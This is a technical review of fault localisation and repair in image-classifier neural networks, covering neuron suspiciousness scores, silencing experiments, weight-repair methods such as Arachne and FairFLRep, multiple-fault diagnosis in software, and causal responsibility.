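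Even when both lists have the same length k, that length affects the result. In a layer of 512 neurons, two random lists have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.01 with 10 neurons each, 0.05 with 50 and 0.33 with 256. An index of 0.3 is therefore strong agreement for lists of 10 but below chance for lists of 256. Reporting the overlap for several values of k, each with its chance value, avoids relying on one convenient k. Overlap is also likely to be higher in early layers than in late ones, so reporting it for several layers avoids relying on one convenient layer.

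The choice of correctly classified images for comparison also affects which neurons look suspicious. Eniser and colleagues score each class separately, so their lists for cats and lorries may differ just because the two classes activate different neurons when the network classifies them correctly. Cats taken for dogs and cats taken for frogs are easier to compare because both can be scored against the same group of correctly classified cats. For misclassifications with different true classes, a researcher can use a common group of correctly classified images from all ten classes, but neurons that detect dogs will then score high whenever the predicted class is "dog".

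Finally, both lists must come from the same trained network. The order of neurons within a dense layer is arbitrary, so swapping neuron 17 with neuron 90, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. Retraining the network from different starting weights may put a whisker detector anywhere in the layer, or produce none. Neuron 17 in the first network therefore has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the second, so the two lists would overlap at about the level of chance even if both networks had the same weakness.

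A researcher can compare the pattern of overlap across networks. If, in each of five separately trained networks, two halves of one error type share about 38 neurons and halves of different types share about 12, the difference probably isn't an accident of one training run.

### Evidence from existing studies

Few studies report how much the lists of suspicious neurons for different error types overlap. Researchers more often measure how accuracy changes when they excite these neurons or change their weights.

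The closest evidence comes from gradients rather than hit spectra. Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, studied which convolutional filters were most involved when a ResNet-50 network misclassified ImageNet photographs. For each image, they calculated how much a small change in each weight would change the loss, in either direction, and averaged these values over each filter's weights to get a profile with one number per filter.

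At first, the filters near the input had the largest numbers for nearly all images. So Levin and colleagues subtracted each filter's average over the whole validation set and divided by its standard deviation. A high number then meant the filter was unusually involved in that image. They then looked for the images with the most similar profiles, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions.

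The images most similar to a misclassified one were mostly other errors involving the same two classes, in either direction. For example, the four nearest neighbours of a Great Pyrenees image misclassified as a kuvasz, another large white dog, all showed the same confusion or its reverse. The search covered all 1,000 classes in the validation set, so chance would produce far fewer matches within a pair of classes. Levin and colleagues suggest that the shared filters are important for telling the two classes apart but poorly tuned for it.

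But part of this result follows from the method. Suppose a network gives a cat a probability of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". With the usual loss function for classifiers, the gradient is +0.8 at the "dog" score and −0.8 at the "cat" score. For a dog mistaken for a cat with the same confidence, the signs are reversed. Backpropagation then passes these values through the same weights, and the profile keeps only the sizes of the gradients. The two mistakes therefore tend to produce similar profiles, as do any two errors with the same pair of classes, whether or not any filter is badly tuned.

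The class pair doesn't fully explain what Levin and colleagues found. In one group of neighbours, all confusions between beagles and basset hounds, the photographs either were taken from a high angle or left out the dog's legs. Leg length is a major difference between the two breeds, so these images seem to share a reason for the error as well as a pair of labels. But a hit spectrum counts activity, not gradients, and it might give quite different lists of suspicious neurons for beagles mistaken for basset hounds and basset hounds mistaken for beagles. We therefore can't use the similarity of the gradient profiles to estimate how much those lists overlap.

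Their adjustment for filters that are prominent on every image could also be useful for suspiciousness scores. A researcher could subtract each neuron's average score over all error types, which would move always-active neurons down the lists. With only two error types, though, any neuron above its average for one type would be below it for the other, so the lists could not overlap. For example, a neuron that scores 0.8 for one type and 0.3 for the other averages 0.55, so its adjusted scores are +0.25 and −0.25. The average therefore has to cover many error types, and the baseline needs the same adjustment.

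Research on repair offers more indirect evidence. In repeated runs, *Arachne* kept selecting the same weights when repairing a single type of error, but a wider range when the errors were chosen at random. *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, by Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues, reports that methods which locate and adjust responsible weights do worse when they deal with several kinds of misclassification at once. Their method, DistrRep, first finds the best changes for each critical kind of error, such as those involving pedestrians, and then combines the changes in one network according to how dangerous each mistake would be. On three networks and a set of driving images, DistrRep worked better than retraining and repair methods that ignored the risks.

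Those results fit the idea that different errors depend on different weights, but they don't establish it. Separate searches may be easier because each has one goal, and the priority given to dangerous errors may account for some of the advantage. Measuring how much the changed weights overlap would help to tell these explanations apart. A program can copy the changes for two error types into one network if they affect different weights, though the changes may still interfere with each other's effects. If one set of changes raises a weight that the other lowers, the program has to choose between them or compromise.

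The same measurement would be useful for errors grouped by something other than class. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) looks for weights that make a classifier treat groups of people unequally. It divides the images by a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and by whether the prediction was right, then analyses each weight's effect on the loss and on the output. One could list the suspicious weights separately for errors on women and errors on men, then count the weights that appear in both lists. If the test set contained far fewer errors on women, the list for women would be noisier, and the overlap might be small only because there were fewer images.

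## Testing causes by silencing neurons and changing weights

Even if two halves of the images with one type of error gave exactly the same list of suspicious neurons, this would show only that those neurons are reliably active on those errors. Testing whether they contribute to the errors requires changing the neurons and checking whether the errors disappear.

### What an intervention adds to the counts

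Neurons D and E from the earlier example have the same suspiciousness score, although D is an ordinary dog detector and E is not. Suppose a researcher silences each of them by setting its output to zero, does the same to 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same layer that are active about as often, and counts what changes:

| Silenced neuron | Cats taken for dogs that become correct (of 50) | Correct images that become wrong (of 700) |
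|---|---|---|
| D | 18 | 41 |
| E | 17 | 3 |
| Average random neuron | 4 | 5 |

Silencing D or E fixes far more errors than silencing a random neuron, so both helped produce the answer "dog" on those images. But silencing D also breaks 41 correct answers, because the network uses D to recognise real dogs. E is therefore the better candidate for a fault, and the counts alone were not enough to show this.

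The random neurons are needed because in some errors the top two scores are nearly equal. If an image scores 5.1 for "dog" and 5.0 for "cat", almost any disturbance can reverse the order, so silencing a neuron unrelated to the confusion will fix a few such images.

Silencing a neuron isolates its effect better than altering the image does, since a changed pixel affects many neurons at once. But if the neuron is active on every image, setting its output to zero gives the next layer values unlike any it received in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the output with its average over many images disrupts the network less. Silencing a neuron that contributed to an error may also fail to remove the error, if other neurons contribute to it too.

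### Selective neurons and important neurons

Researchers have mostly silenced neurons to learn which ones a network needs for its correct answers. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) describe experiments at DeepMind in which they deleted neurons from image classifiers, singly and in groups, and measured how far performance fell. They wanted to know whether easily interpreted neurons, such as a "cat neuron" active only on images of cats, matter more than neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as a burger, a giraffe and a house.

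Morcos and Barrett found little relationship between a neuron's selectivity and its importance. This is a reason for caution about suspiciousness scores, which also infer a neuron's role from the images on which it is active. The parallel is loose, because they compared classes of images with each other, rather than errors with correct answers, and measured general performance rather than the number of errors removed.

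They also found that networks that classify new images well withstood the deletion of groups of neurons better than networks that had memorised their training images. Silencing one neuron in a good classifier may therefore change very little, even if that neuron contributes to an error. Testing neurons only one at a time could make every suspicious neuron seem uninvolved.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, silenced neurons in groups and found a pattern that was not visible from selectivity alone. They used four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For a given class, such as bookcases, they measured each neuron's selectivity (how much more active it was on bookcases than on other images) and magnitude (how active it was on average). They divided each layer into four groups by selectivity, then split each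 of those into four by magnitude, which gave 16 groups of equal size.

They tested each group in two ways. First, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the class from the group's outputs alone. Second, they silenced the whole group and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes.

Probing and silencing singled out different neurons. Probes did best with highly selective groups, including groups that were much less active on the target class than on others. Silencing these less active groups did not affect the network's ability to identify the class. Silencing the group that was both the most selective and the most active did the most damage. In AlexNet, silencing that group in the third convolutional layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. For the junco, a small bird, the largest effect was in a dense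 layer and never exceeded 60 places.

The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In the other two networks, the same group mattered most, but several other groups also mattered. Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weak effects because they silenced single neurons chosen by selectivity alone, which mixes influential neurons with many that have no influence.

Hit spectra ignore magnitude. If magnitude matters as much for errors as for correct answers, they omit half of what is needed to predict the effect of silencing. One could test this by dividing neurons into 16 groups by suspiciousness and magnitude, silencing each group on the misclassified images, and counting how many images are then classified correctly.

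### Switching off the filters behind a single error

Levin and colleagues applied silencing directly to errors. Their method, parameter saliency, uses the filter profiles described earlier, which measure how unusually sensitive the loss on one image is to each filter. If a filter's gradients average 0.05 in size on a misclassified image, against a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 over all images, its saliency is (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.01 = 3. The images must come from outside the training set, because training reduces the gradients on training images to nearly zero.

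Misclassified images had higher saliencies on average than correctly classified ones, especially in the deeper layers. Levin and colleagues take this as evidence that salient filters are the malfunctioning ones, but the loss function would produce much of the difference even if no filter were at fault. When the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99, the gradient with respect to that class's score has a magnitude of 0.01. When the probability is 0.2, the magnitude is 0.8. Backpropagation then starts from a value 80 times as large, so gradients will tend to be larger throughout the network.

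The silencing experiment is better evidence. For each ImageNet validation image that a ResNet-50 misclassified, Levin and colleagues switched off up to 100 of the most salient filters for that image. They did the same with random filters and with the least salient ones.

Switching off the 100 most salient filters reduced the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for random filters and no effect for the least salient. The share of errors corrected peaked at 12 per cent, when about 30 filters were switched off, roughly 0.1 per cent of the network's total. Switching off random filters corrected errors at a much slower rate. Switching off the least salient filters corrected fewer still, but it did correct some, which confirms that a slight disturbance is enough to correct a few errors.

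So the method finds filters that matter for the error, and does so much better than random choice. Yet 88 per cent of the errors remained even at the best setting. The network's confidence in the true class rose by less than 2 percentage points at its peak, with about 20 filters switched off, and fell as more were removed. Switching off salient filters mainly lowered its confidence in the wrong class, and most of that lost confidence must have gone to other wrong classes.

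The random filters are also a lenient comparison. Levin and colleagues choose salient filters for their unusually strong effect on the image being tested, and removing any strong influence tends to lower the score of the leading class, which is always wrong on a misclassified image. A stricter comparison would use filters that change the output by the same amount but have low saliency for the error. It would also measure the damage to other images, since the published results cover only the image used to choose the filters. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that pruning destroys filters rather than correcting them, and that some of those filters may be essential.

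Levin and colleagues also traced salient filters back to parts of the image. The network labelled one photograph of a great white shark "killer whale" with 78 per cent confidence. The photograph also contained a seal and a boat, which both strongly affected the ten most salient filters. Covering only the seal did not change the label, but covering both the seal and the boat corrected it. When the researchers pasted the same region into 40 other photographs of great white sharks, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75 per cent on average.

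A larger test supports this example. Covering the most salient background areas of misclassified images raised the score of the correct class and lowered that of the wrong one, while covering the same number of random background pixels made no significant difference. These results are good evidence that the highlighted regions contribute to the errors, but weaker evidence about the filters, because many other filters process the same regions.

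### Correcting one image to correct others

If two errors share a cause, fixing it for one should also help with the other. Levin and colleagues tested this by changing weights instead of removing them. They took one misclassified image and adjusted the weights of a limited number of filters by a single step of training on that image. They then tested the network on the image's ten nearest neighbours, which are the misclassified images with the most similar saliency profiles. These neighbours came from ImageNet-v2, a separately collected test set, and were not used in the adjustment. Levin and colleagues repeated the experiment for more than 10,000 images.

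Adjusting the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6 per cent of the total, corrected as many of the chosen images as adjusting the entire network. It also corrected more of their neighbours than adjusting 150 random filters or the 150 least salient ones. This is the most direct evidence that some errors share a source in the network's weights, because a change based on one photograph also corrected others that the network had never trained on.

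The kind of source they share is less clear. The neighbours are mostly errors between the same two classes, in either direction. For example, if the chosen image is a Great Pyrenees that the network labels "kuvasz", the adjustment might make the network more likely to answer "Great Pyrenees" for both breeds. That would fix other Great Pyrenees with the same wrong label, but it would push any kuvasz labelled "Great Pyrenees" further from the correct answer. Alternatively, the adjustment might improve a filter that detects a real difference between the breeds, which should reduce errors in both directions. The published averages combine the two directions, so they do not distinguish between these explanations.

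Selecting neighbours also requires their true labels, because each saliency profile is calculated from one. The adjustment itself does not use these labels, as Levin and colleagues point out, but the labels help determine which images it is tested on. Comparing these neighbours with randomly chosen errors from the same pair of classes would show whether the profile adds anything to the labels.

### How Arachne chooses and changes weights

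Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove chosen errors permanently. Their method, Arachne, changes only the weights leading into the output layer, which DeepFault leaves out of its scores. They reasoned that changes in earlier layers would spread more widely and disturb more correct answers. Arachne can therefore alter how the network uses its last hidden neurons, but not what they detect.

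Arachne measures two things for each weight on the misclassified images. One is the gradient of the loss, which shows how much changing the weight would reduce the error. The other is the forward impact: the weight multiplied by the output of the neuron it comes from. A weight can have a large gradient and little current influence, or the reverse, so Arachne looks for weights that do well on both. It first keeps the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each image to be repaired. From these it selects every weight that no other weight matches or beats on both measures, a set known as the Pareto front. For example:

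| Weight | Gradient | Forward impact | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | No, weight 2 is higher on both |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |

Particle swarm optimisation then searches for new values for the selected weights. It moves 100 candidate solutions through the range of possible values, pulling each towards its own best solution so far and the best solution so far among all the candidates. A solution scores well if it corrects the chosen errors and preserves the right answers on 200 other images.

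Sohn and colleagues compared this selection with selection by gradient alone and with random selection by trying to repair one misclassified image at a time, 30 times per network. On a network for German traffic signs, Arachne succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts, selection by gradient alone in 33 per cent, and random selection in none. On a CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 37, 23 and 0 per cent.

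The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the random method changed only as many weights as there were images to repair, here just one, while Arachne could change several. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 40,960 weights, and eight out of ten lead to classes other than the true one and the predicted one. Changing a weight that leads to "frog", for example, cannot turn a prediction of "dog" into "cat". A fairer random control would change as many weights as Arachne does, all leading from neurons active on the image to "cat" or "dog".

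### What the repair of one error type costs

Arachne's best-known result is for the CIFAR-10 network's most common error, mistaking cats for dogs. Using five examples, Arachne reduced these errors by 27.5 per cent in the training images and 21.3 per cent in the test images. Sohn and colleagues had deliberately stopped training the network early, at about 85 per cent accuracy on the training images and 70 per cent on the test images, so its errors may have been easier to fix than those of a fully trained classifier.

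Across all 10,000 test images, the repair corrected 106 errors on average, 90 of them on cats, and introduced 98 new ones, 51 of them on dogs. The repaired network was more likely to answer "cat", including when the image showed a dog. Sohn and colleagues describe a repair as a shift in the network's priorities rather than new learning. If the selected weights had been defective in the way that line 4 of the five-line program is, correcting them should not have caused so many new errors on dogs.

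They also compared Arachne with continuing to train the network on the same few images. Training corrected 549 test images and broke 452. Arachne broke fewer images in total, and far fewer in classes other than cats and dogs. But it also corrected fewer, and it broke 0.92 images for every one it corrected, compared with 0.82 for training.

The side effects were larger in a fully trained CIFAR-10 network. Sohn and colleagues used Arachne to try to repair 20 misclassified images one after another, and 15 of the repairs succeeded. Over these repairs, accuracy on 5,000 other images fell from 72.3 to 70.0 per cent, a net loss of about 115 correct answers. The effects of individual repairs varied widely. One that targeted a horse labelled "automobile" also corrected more than 30 images it had not targeted, but it introduced new errors, mostly on images of deer.

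### One error type or several

Sohn and colleagues tested whether errors of one type are easier to repair together than a mixture. In each of 30 runs on the under-trained CIFAR-10 network, they gave Arachne five misclassified images, either all of one type or chosen at random from all errors:

| Source of the five errors | Errors corrected | Runs that corrected at least one error and broke none of the 200 correct images | Weights selected per run | Different weights selected over 30 runs |
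|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats taken for dogs | 49% | 80% | 5.4 | 86 |
| Birds taken for deer | 44% | 80% | 5.2 | 68 |
| Dogs taken for cats | 34% | 57% | 4.4 | 79 |
| All errors | 18% | 67% | 5.6 | 145 |

Arachne corrected a much larger share of the errors when they were all of the same type. But a higher proportion of runs succeeded on mixed errors than on dogs misclassified as cats. A run succeeds if it corrects just one image out of five, and a mixed set may be more likely to contain an easy one.

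The last two columns measure stability. For cats taken for dogs, the 30 runs selected an average of 5.4 weights each, for a total of about 163 selections. These included 86 different weights, so Arachne selected each one 1.9 times on average. For the mixture, about 168 selections included 145 different weights, an average of 1.2 times each. The selection step is deterministic, so the variation within a row comes from the choice of five images.

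Sohn and colleagues see the repeated choices as a sign that the selection works, but some repetition follows from how gradients are calculated in the last layer. A weight's gradient in that layer is the neuron's output multiplied by the gradient at the class score. In the earlier example of a cat with a probability of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat", the gradient is zero at every other score, so only weights into those two output units can have nonzero gradients, and the largest belong to weights from the most active neurons. Any five cats misclassified as dogs will therefore lead to the same two output units and, since the images are alike, to many of the same neurons. A mixture of errors involves more output units and should produce more varied weights, even if none of the weights is faulty.

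Mistaking cats for dogs and mistaking dogs for cats involve the same two output units. The overlap between the sets of 86 and 79 weights would therefore be a useful measure of how far the two mistakes depend on the same neurons, but Sohn and colleagues report only the totals.

### Later methods for finding weights to repair

Two recent repair methods aim at other kinds of misbehaviour. They also differ from the earlier work in what they use as a comparison:

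| Work | What it locates | Networks | Compared with random choice? | Compared with a spectrum-based choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin and colleagues | Filters involved in one error | ResNet-50 | Yes | No |
| Sohn and colleagues | Last-layer weights involved in chosen errors | A small convolutional network and two versions of VGG16 | Yes | No |
| Openja and colleagues | Last-layer weights involved in unequal treatment of groups | VGG16, LeNet-5 and a convolutional network for tabular data | No | Yes |
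| Sun and colleagues | Neurons and filters involved in backdoors, adversarial errors and unfairness | VGG13, VGG16, ResNet18 and two small dense networks | Yes | No |

Openja and colleagues' FairFLRep extends Arachne by calculating gradients and forward impacts separately for each group of people. A weight scores high if it matters more for errors on the disadvantaged group than for errors on the other. FairFLRep then selects the weights on the Pareto front and searches for new values that reduce a chosen measure of unfairness, such as the difference in how often the groups receive a favourable prediction.

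Openja and colleagues also built FairMOON, a version that replaces this selection with a spectrum-based one. It ranks neurons by D\* with an exponent of 3 and passes the top 15 per cent to the same search program. This is close to a direct test of whether suspiciousness scores identify the right neurons to intervene on.

They compared the versions on networks that predict a person's gender from a photograph, using four collections of faces, two networks and four measures of fairness, for a total of 32 comparisons. FairFLRep was fairer than FairMOON in 15, equal in 7 and less fair in 4, which leaves six unaccounted for. Three of the four comparisons in which FairFLRep was less fair used VGG16 and the same collection of faces. The spectrum-based choice worked well there, but its results varied widely elsewhere, and on some networks it made the predictions less fair than before the repair.

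Gradients did better than hit spectra in this comparison, but the number of weights searched may partly explain the result. The top 15 per cent of neurons may be a much longer list than a Pareto front, and a search with 100 candidates has more trouble with many weights than with few. D\* also tends to rank always-active neurons highly, so Tarantula or Ochiai might have done better. Without a random selection of the same size for comparison, we cannot tell whether FairMOON's scores contributed to its successes.

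When Openja and colleagues used Arachne's original selection with their own search program, the result was as fair as FairFLRep's in 23 of the 32 comparisons and less fair in 7, so the choice between the two gradient-based selections usually made no measurable difference in fairness. Making a network fairer also differs from removing its errors, because a repair can narrow the gap between two groups by making more mistakes on the favoured one. FairFLRep produced a less accurate network than the original Arachne in 19 of the 32 comparisons and a more accurate one in 10.

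Sun and colleagues do include a random baseline for their method, SHARPEN. SHARPEN estimates each neuron's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in the output when the neuron joins a group of other neurons, across all possible groups. An exact calculation would take far too long, so SHARPEN uses an approximation called Deep SHAP. For a backdoor, it compares these values between the attacked network and a clean one to find the most affected layers, then the most affected neurons within them. Another search program adjusts the weights of those neurons.

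To test the selection, Sun and colleagues repaired the top-ranked neurons, the bottom-ranked neurons and random neurons in turn:

| Problem | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of a backdoor (VGG13) | −99.1% | −0.5% | −0.1% |
| Success of an adversarial attack (VGG13) | −95.0% | −0.5% | −0.7% |
| Unfairness by race (dense network) | −90.8% | −36.4% | −16.7% |

Removing the backdoor reduced the network's accuracy by only 0.6 per cent, but the same kind of repair reduced VGG16's accuracy by 11.3 per cent.

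These differences from random choice are much larger than those Levin and colleagues found for ordinary errors. But Sun and colleagues had the advantage of a clean network in the backdoor case, and the adversarial attack was designed only to make the network output "airplane". Unfairness, which arises from the training data without an attacker, was easier to reduce with random neurons, which suggests that it depends less on a few particular neurons. Sun and colleagues did not apply SHARPEN to ordinary mistakes such as cats taken for dogs.

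### Different repairs for the same fault

A successful repair is stronger evidence of a cause if no other repair works as well. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical study of fault localisation techniques for deep neural networks*, looked for alternatives to known repairs. The faults they studied were mistakes in a network's design or training settings. Starting from a faulty version, they changed one setting at a time, such as an activation function, the learning rate or the number of neurons in a layer. They trained each new version ten times and made further changes to the most accurate ones, searching for up to 48 hours per fault.

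In one example that Humbatova and colleagues took from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, the known repair changed the loss function, the learning rate and two activation functions. They found 13 other versions that performed at least as well, and these differed from the known repair in an average of 9.5 of 12 settings. Across the benchmark, they found an average of 53 alternatives for each artificial fault and 20 for each real one, although they found none for 11 of the 33 faults.

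The alternative repairs changed the assessment of tools that look for such faults. The best tool named 33 per cent of the settings in the known repairs on average, and 55 per cent when Humbatova and colleagues compared its answer with whichever working repair matched it best. Some of this rise is automatic, since having dozens of repairs gives an answer more chances to match. Still, a tool that names a different setting from the one a programmer changed is not necessarily wrong.

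These results do not carry over directly to weights. Changing a training setting produces a new network in which every weight may be different, whereas a repair like Arachne's keeps nearly all the old weights. But we have stronger reason to expect alternative repairs among weights, because a network has so many and each can take any value. Suppose an image of a cat scores 4 for "cat" and 6 for "dog", and two neurons with outputs of 1 and 4 both feed into "dog". Lowering the first neuron's weight into "dog" by 2.1 corrects the classification, and so does lowering the second neuron's by 0.6. Raising weights into "cat" or combining smaller changes in many different ways would also work. Requiring the network to keep its other correct answers rules out some of these repairs but usually leaves more than one.

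Arachne's results support the same conclusion. Of its 30 runs on cats misclassified as dogs, 24 corrected at least one image without causing an error on any of the 200 correctly classified images. Each run changed only about five weights, but together the runs changed 86 different weights. Many different small sets of weights can therefore reduce the same type of error.

Even the five-line program has more than one repair. Changing line 5 to print the absolute value of x − y would make every test pass without changing line 4. The specification still shows that line 4 is wrong, but a network has no comparable specification for its weights. If changing either of two sets of weights repairs the same error equally well, we cannot tell which set was at fault.

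## What a small overlap implies about causes

Suppose a researcher compares the suspicious neurons for many pairs of error types and finds that most pairs share only a few. It is tempting to conclude that no neuron is to blame for the network's errors in general. The argument has three premises:

1. A faulty neuron contributes to many errors, so many errors should implicate it.
2. Suspiciousness scores find the faulty neurons.
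3. Different error sets give high scores to mostly different neurons.

Therefore, no neuron is a general culprit, meaning a neuron whose badly set weights cause errors of many types.

Even if all three premises are true, a small overlap doesn't rule out a neuron that causes misclassifications generally. Two lists of 50 that share five neurons have a Jaccard index of only 0.05, but one of those five could still be such a neuron. It therefore matters which neurons the lists share as well as how many.

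### Programs with several faults

When a program has several faults, different failures can correctly lead to different lines. *Augmenting Automated Spectrum Based Fault Localization for Multiple Faults*, by Chatterjee, Campos and colleagues, gives an example with four components, of which 1 and 3 are faulty. The table shows each component's Ochiai score for all three failures together, then for each fault's failures separately, with the same two passing tests each time.

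| Component | Test 1 (fail) | Test 2 (pass) | Test 3 (fail) | Test 4 (fail) | Test 5 (pass) | All failures | Tests 1 and 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (faulty) | • | | • | | | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | • | • | • | • | • | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 3 (faulty) | | | | • | | 0.58 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | • | • | | • | | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The top two components are 1 and 2 for one set of failures, and 3 and 4 for the other. The lists don't overlap, yet the top component in each is faulty. If a network has many narrow faults like these, premise 1 is false. In such a network, no neuron is responsible for misclassifications in general, but that doesn't mean the suspicious neurons are harmless.

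Pooling the failures puts component 3 last, because it runs in only one of the three failing tests. Even component 2, which is correct and runs in every test, ranks higher. If a programmer repairs component 1 and runs the tests again, only test 4 fails, and component 3 rises to first place with a score of 1.

Such interference is common. De Souza and colleagues cite two experiments that found it in 67 and 80 per cent of programs. Additional faults made the first fault only about 2 per cent harder to find, but the others became harder to find as the number of faults grew. A list computed from all of a network's errors may likewise reflect its most common weakness and miss the rest.

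*Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) presents FLITSR, a remedy that needs no repairs along the way. It takes the highest-ranked part of the program, removes the failing tests that ran it, and ranks the parts again using the remaining tests. It repeats this until no failing tests are left, then drops any selected part that is not needed to account for the failures. Every failing test ran at least one of the parts that remain. In experiments with up to 32 planted faults per program and up to 14 real ones, FLITSR generally reduced the number of correct parts a programmer would inspect by 30 to 90 per cent. For most programs, though, several different sets of parts account for all the failures.

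### Diagnosing several faults at once

Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2011), in *Simultaneous debugging of software faults*, reason about groups of components directly. If a test that ran only components 1 and 3 fails, at least one of the two must be faulty. Each failing test gives such a constraint, and the method looks for the minimal groups of components that satisfy all of them.

The example has seven components, of which 1, 2 and 3 are faulty. Six of its 13 tests fail. Tarantula ranks two correct components first, and Ochiai ranks another correct one first. Component 3 ties for last place under both formulas. The constraints leave three minimal explanations: component 1 alone, components 2 and 3 together, or components 3 and 6 together.

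The method then estimates the probability of each explanation, given all the passing and failing tests. Component 1 gets 98 per cent and the pair 2 and 3 gets about 1 per cent. Both explanations fit the tests equally well, so the difference comes entirely from the prior assumption that each component has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, which makes two faults much less likely than one. The true explanation, that all three components are faulty, is not on the list because component 1 alone is enough to explain every failure. Abreu and colleagues show that with enough tests the false explanations disappear, except those involving components that run in every test.

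Barinel, one of the formulas used on neurons, comes from a framework of the same name for multiple-fault diagnosis, which Abreu, Zoeteweij and Van Gemund (2009) introduced in *Spectrum-based multiple fault localization*. Hashemifar and colleagues applied the Barinel score to neurons one at a time, without the framework's reasoning about groups.

The 2011 method generally did better than Tarantula and Ochiai on real programs with two or three planted faults. The advantage was small for one program whose 1,608 tests produced only eight different patterns of executed lines.

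The method would be difficult to apply to a network because its constraints hold only if every failure involves a faulty component that ran. A network can misclassify an image because a neuron stayed inactive, or without having any faulty neuron. Any neuron that is always active would also explain all the errors by itself.

There would be far too many explanations even without always-active neurons. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, each active on a random half of all images, and the network makes 30 errors. By chance, about 23 pairs of neurons and 400,000 groups of three would have at least one active member on every error. Many more errors would eliminate most of these groups, but some larger groups would still have an active member on every error.

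### Neurons that accompany an error

Premise 2 fails if the scores pick out neurons that are merely active alongside the real cause. This can also happen when the scores are applied to program statements. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* gives an example where Tarantula, Ochiai and D\* all rank a correct statement first. Only three tests ran that statement, and all three failed, because a fault elsewhere had sent the program there.

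In a network, such correlates can outrank a neuron that contributes to several types of error. Suppose neuron T contributes to two types, cats classified as dogs and lorries classified as cars. T is active on 30 of the 50 errors of each type and on 100 of 700 correctly classified images. Most of the misclassified cats are sitting on grass. Neuron G responds to grass but hardly affects the prediction, and it is active on 45 of those 50 cats and on 100 of the correct images. G's Tarantula score for the cats is 0.86, while T's is 0.81. If ten neurons behave like G on the cats, and ten others respond similarly to wet roads in the lorry photographs, the two top-10 lists have no neuron in common and both leave out T, the only neuron that contributes to both types of error.

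Neurons that detect the predicted class raise a separate problem, since they may help produce the error while working correctly.

Interventions can separate causes from correlates. In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues weakened the connections leading out of a neuron and tested whether the class scores changed significantly. They repeated this 1,000 times on four image classifiers, weakening the connections by different amounts, and between 98 and 100 per cent of the neurons they identified appeared in every run. But only the amount of weakening varied, so the result does not show whether the method would identify the same neurons from different misclassifications.

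### A general culprit in noisy lists

A low count of shared neurons is not enough to support premise 3, because lists based on few images differ by chance. The split-half check and the chance baseline measure this effect. Noise can also hide a neuron that contributes to many types of error when lists are compared in pairs. Suppose such a neuron makes the top 50 in a layer of 512 for half of the 90 error types in a ten-class network. About a quarter of the pairs would have it in both lists. This would add roughly 0.25 to the 4.9 neurons that two lists share by chance, which is too little to notice.

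Counting how many of the 90 lists contain each neuron would reveal the responsible neuron, which would be on about 45 lists, compared with about 9 for a neuron listed by chance. An always-active neuron could also be on about 45, so any neuron found this way still needs a causal test.

### But-for causes and responsibility

The argument also assumes that a neuron either is or is not a cause of an error by itself. The usual test is whether the error would have happened without the neuron. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, makes this test precise. When a variable X has the value x and an outcome occurs, X = x is a but-for cause of the outcome if setting X to some other value x′ would have prevented it.

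This definition is too broad when applied literally to neurons. A ReLU output has no upper limit, so when a network mistakes a cat for a dog, a large enough increase in almost any neuron that adds to the "cat" score would reverse the result, and that neuron's actual output would count as a cause of the error. A more useful test allows only one alternative value, zero, which means switching the neuron off.

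Suppose a classifier scores "dog" 1.0 higher than "cat" on an image of a cat, and scores all other classes far lower. Ten neurons each add 0.3 to that difference, and silencing one does not affect the others.

| Neurons silenced | Lead of "dog" over "cat" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Dog |
| 1 | 0.7 | Dog |
| 3 | 0.1 | Dog |
| 4 | −0.2 | Cat |
| 10 | −2.0 | Cat |

Silencing any one of the ten neurons leaves the prediction unchanged, so none of them is a but-for cause of the error. Yet together they are responsible for it, since "cat" would win by 2.0 without them.

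Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, handle such cases by giving each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every vote for the winner is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. In the network, silencing three of the neurons makes each remaining one decisive, so each neuron has a responsibility of 1/4.

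This number depends on the image as well as the neuron. If "dog" led by only 0.2, each of the same ten neurons would be a but-for cause with a responsibility of 1. If it led by 2.9, correcting the error would require silencing all ten, and each would have a responsibility of 1/10. A neuron can therefore seem decisive for one error and almost irrelevant to another, even though it contributes the same amount to both.

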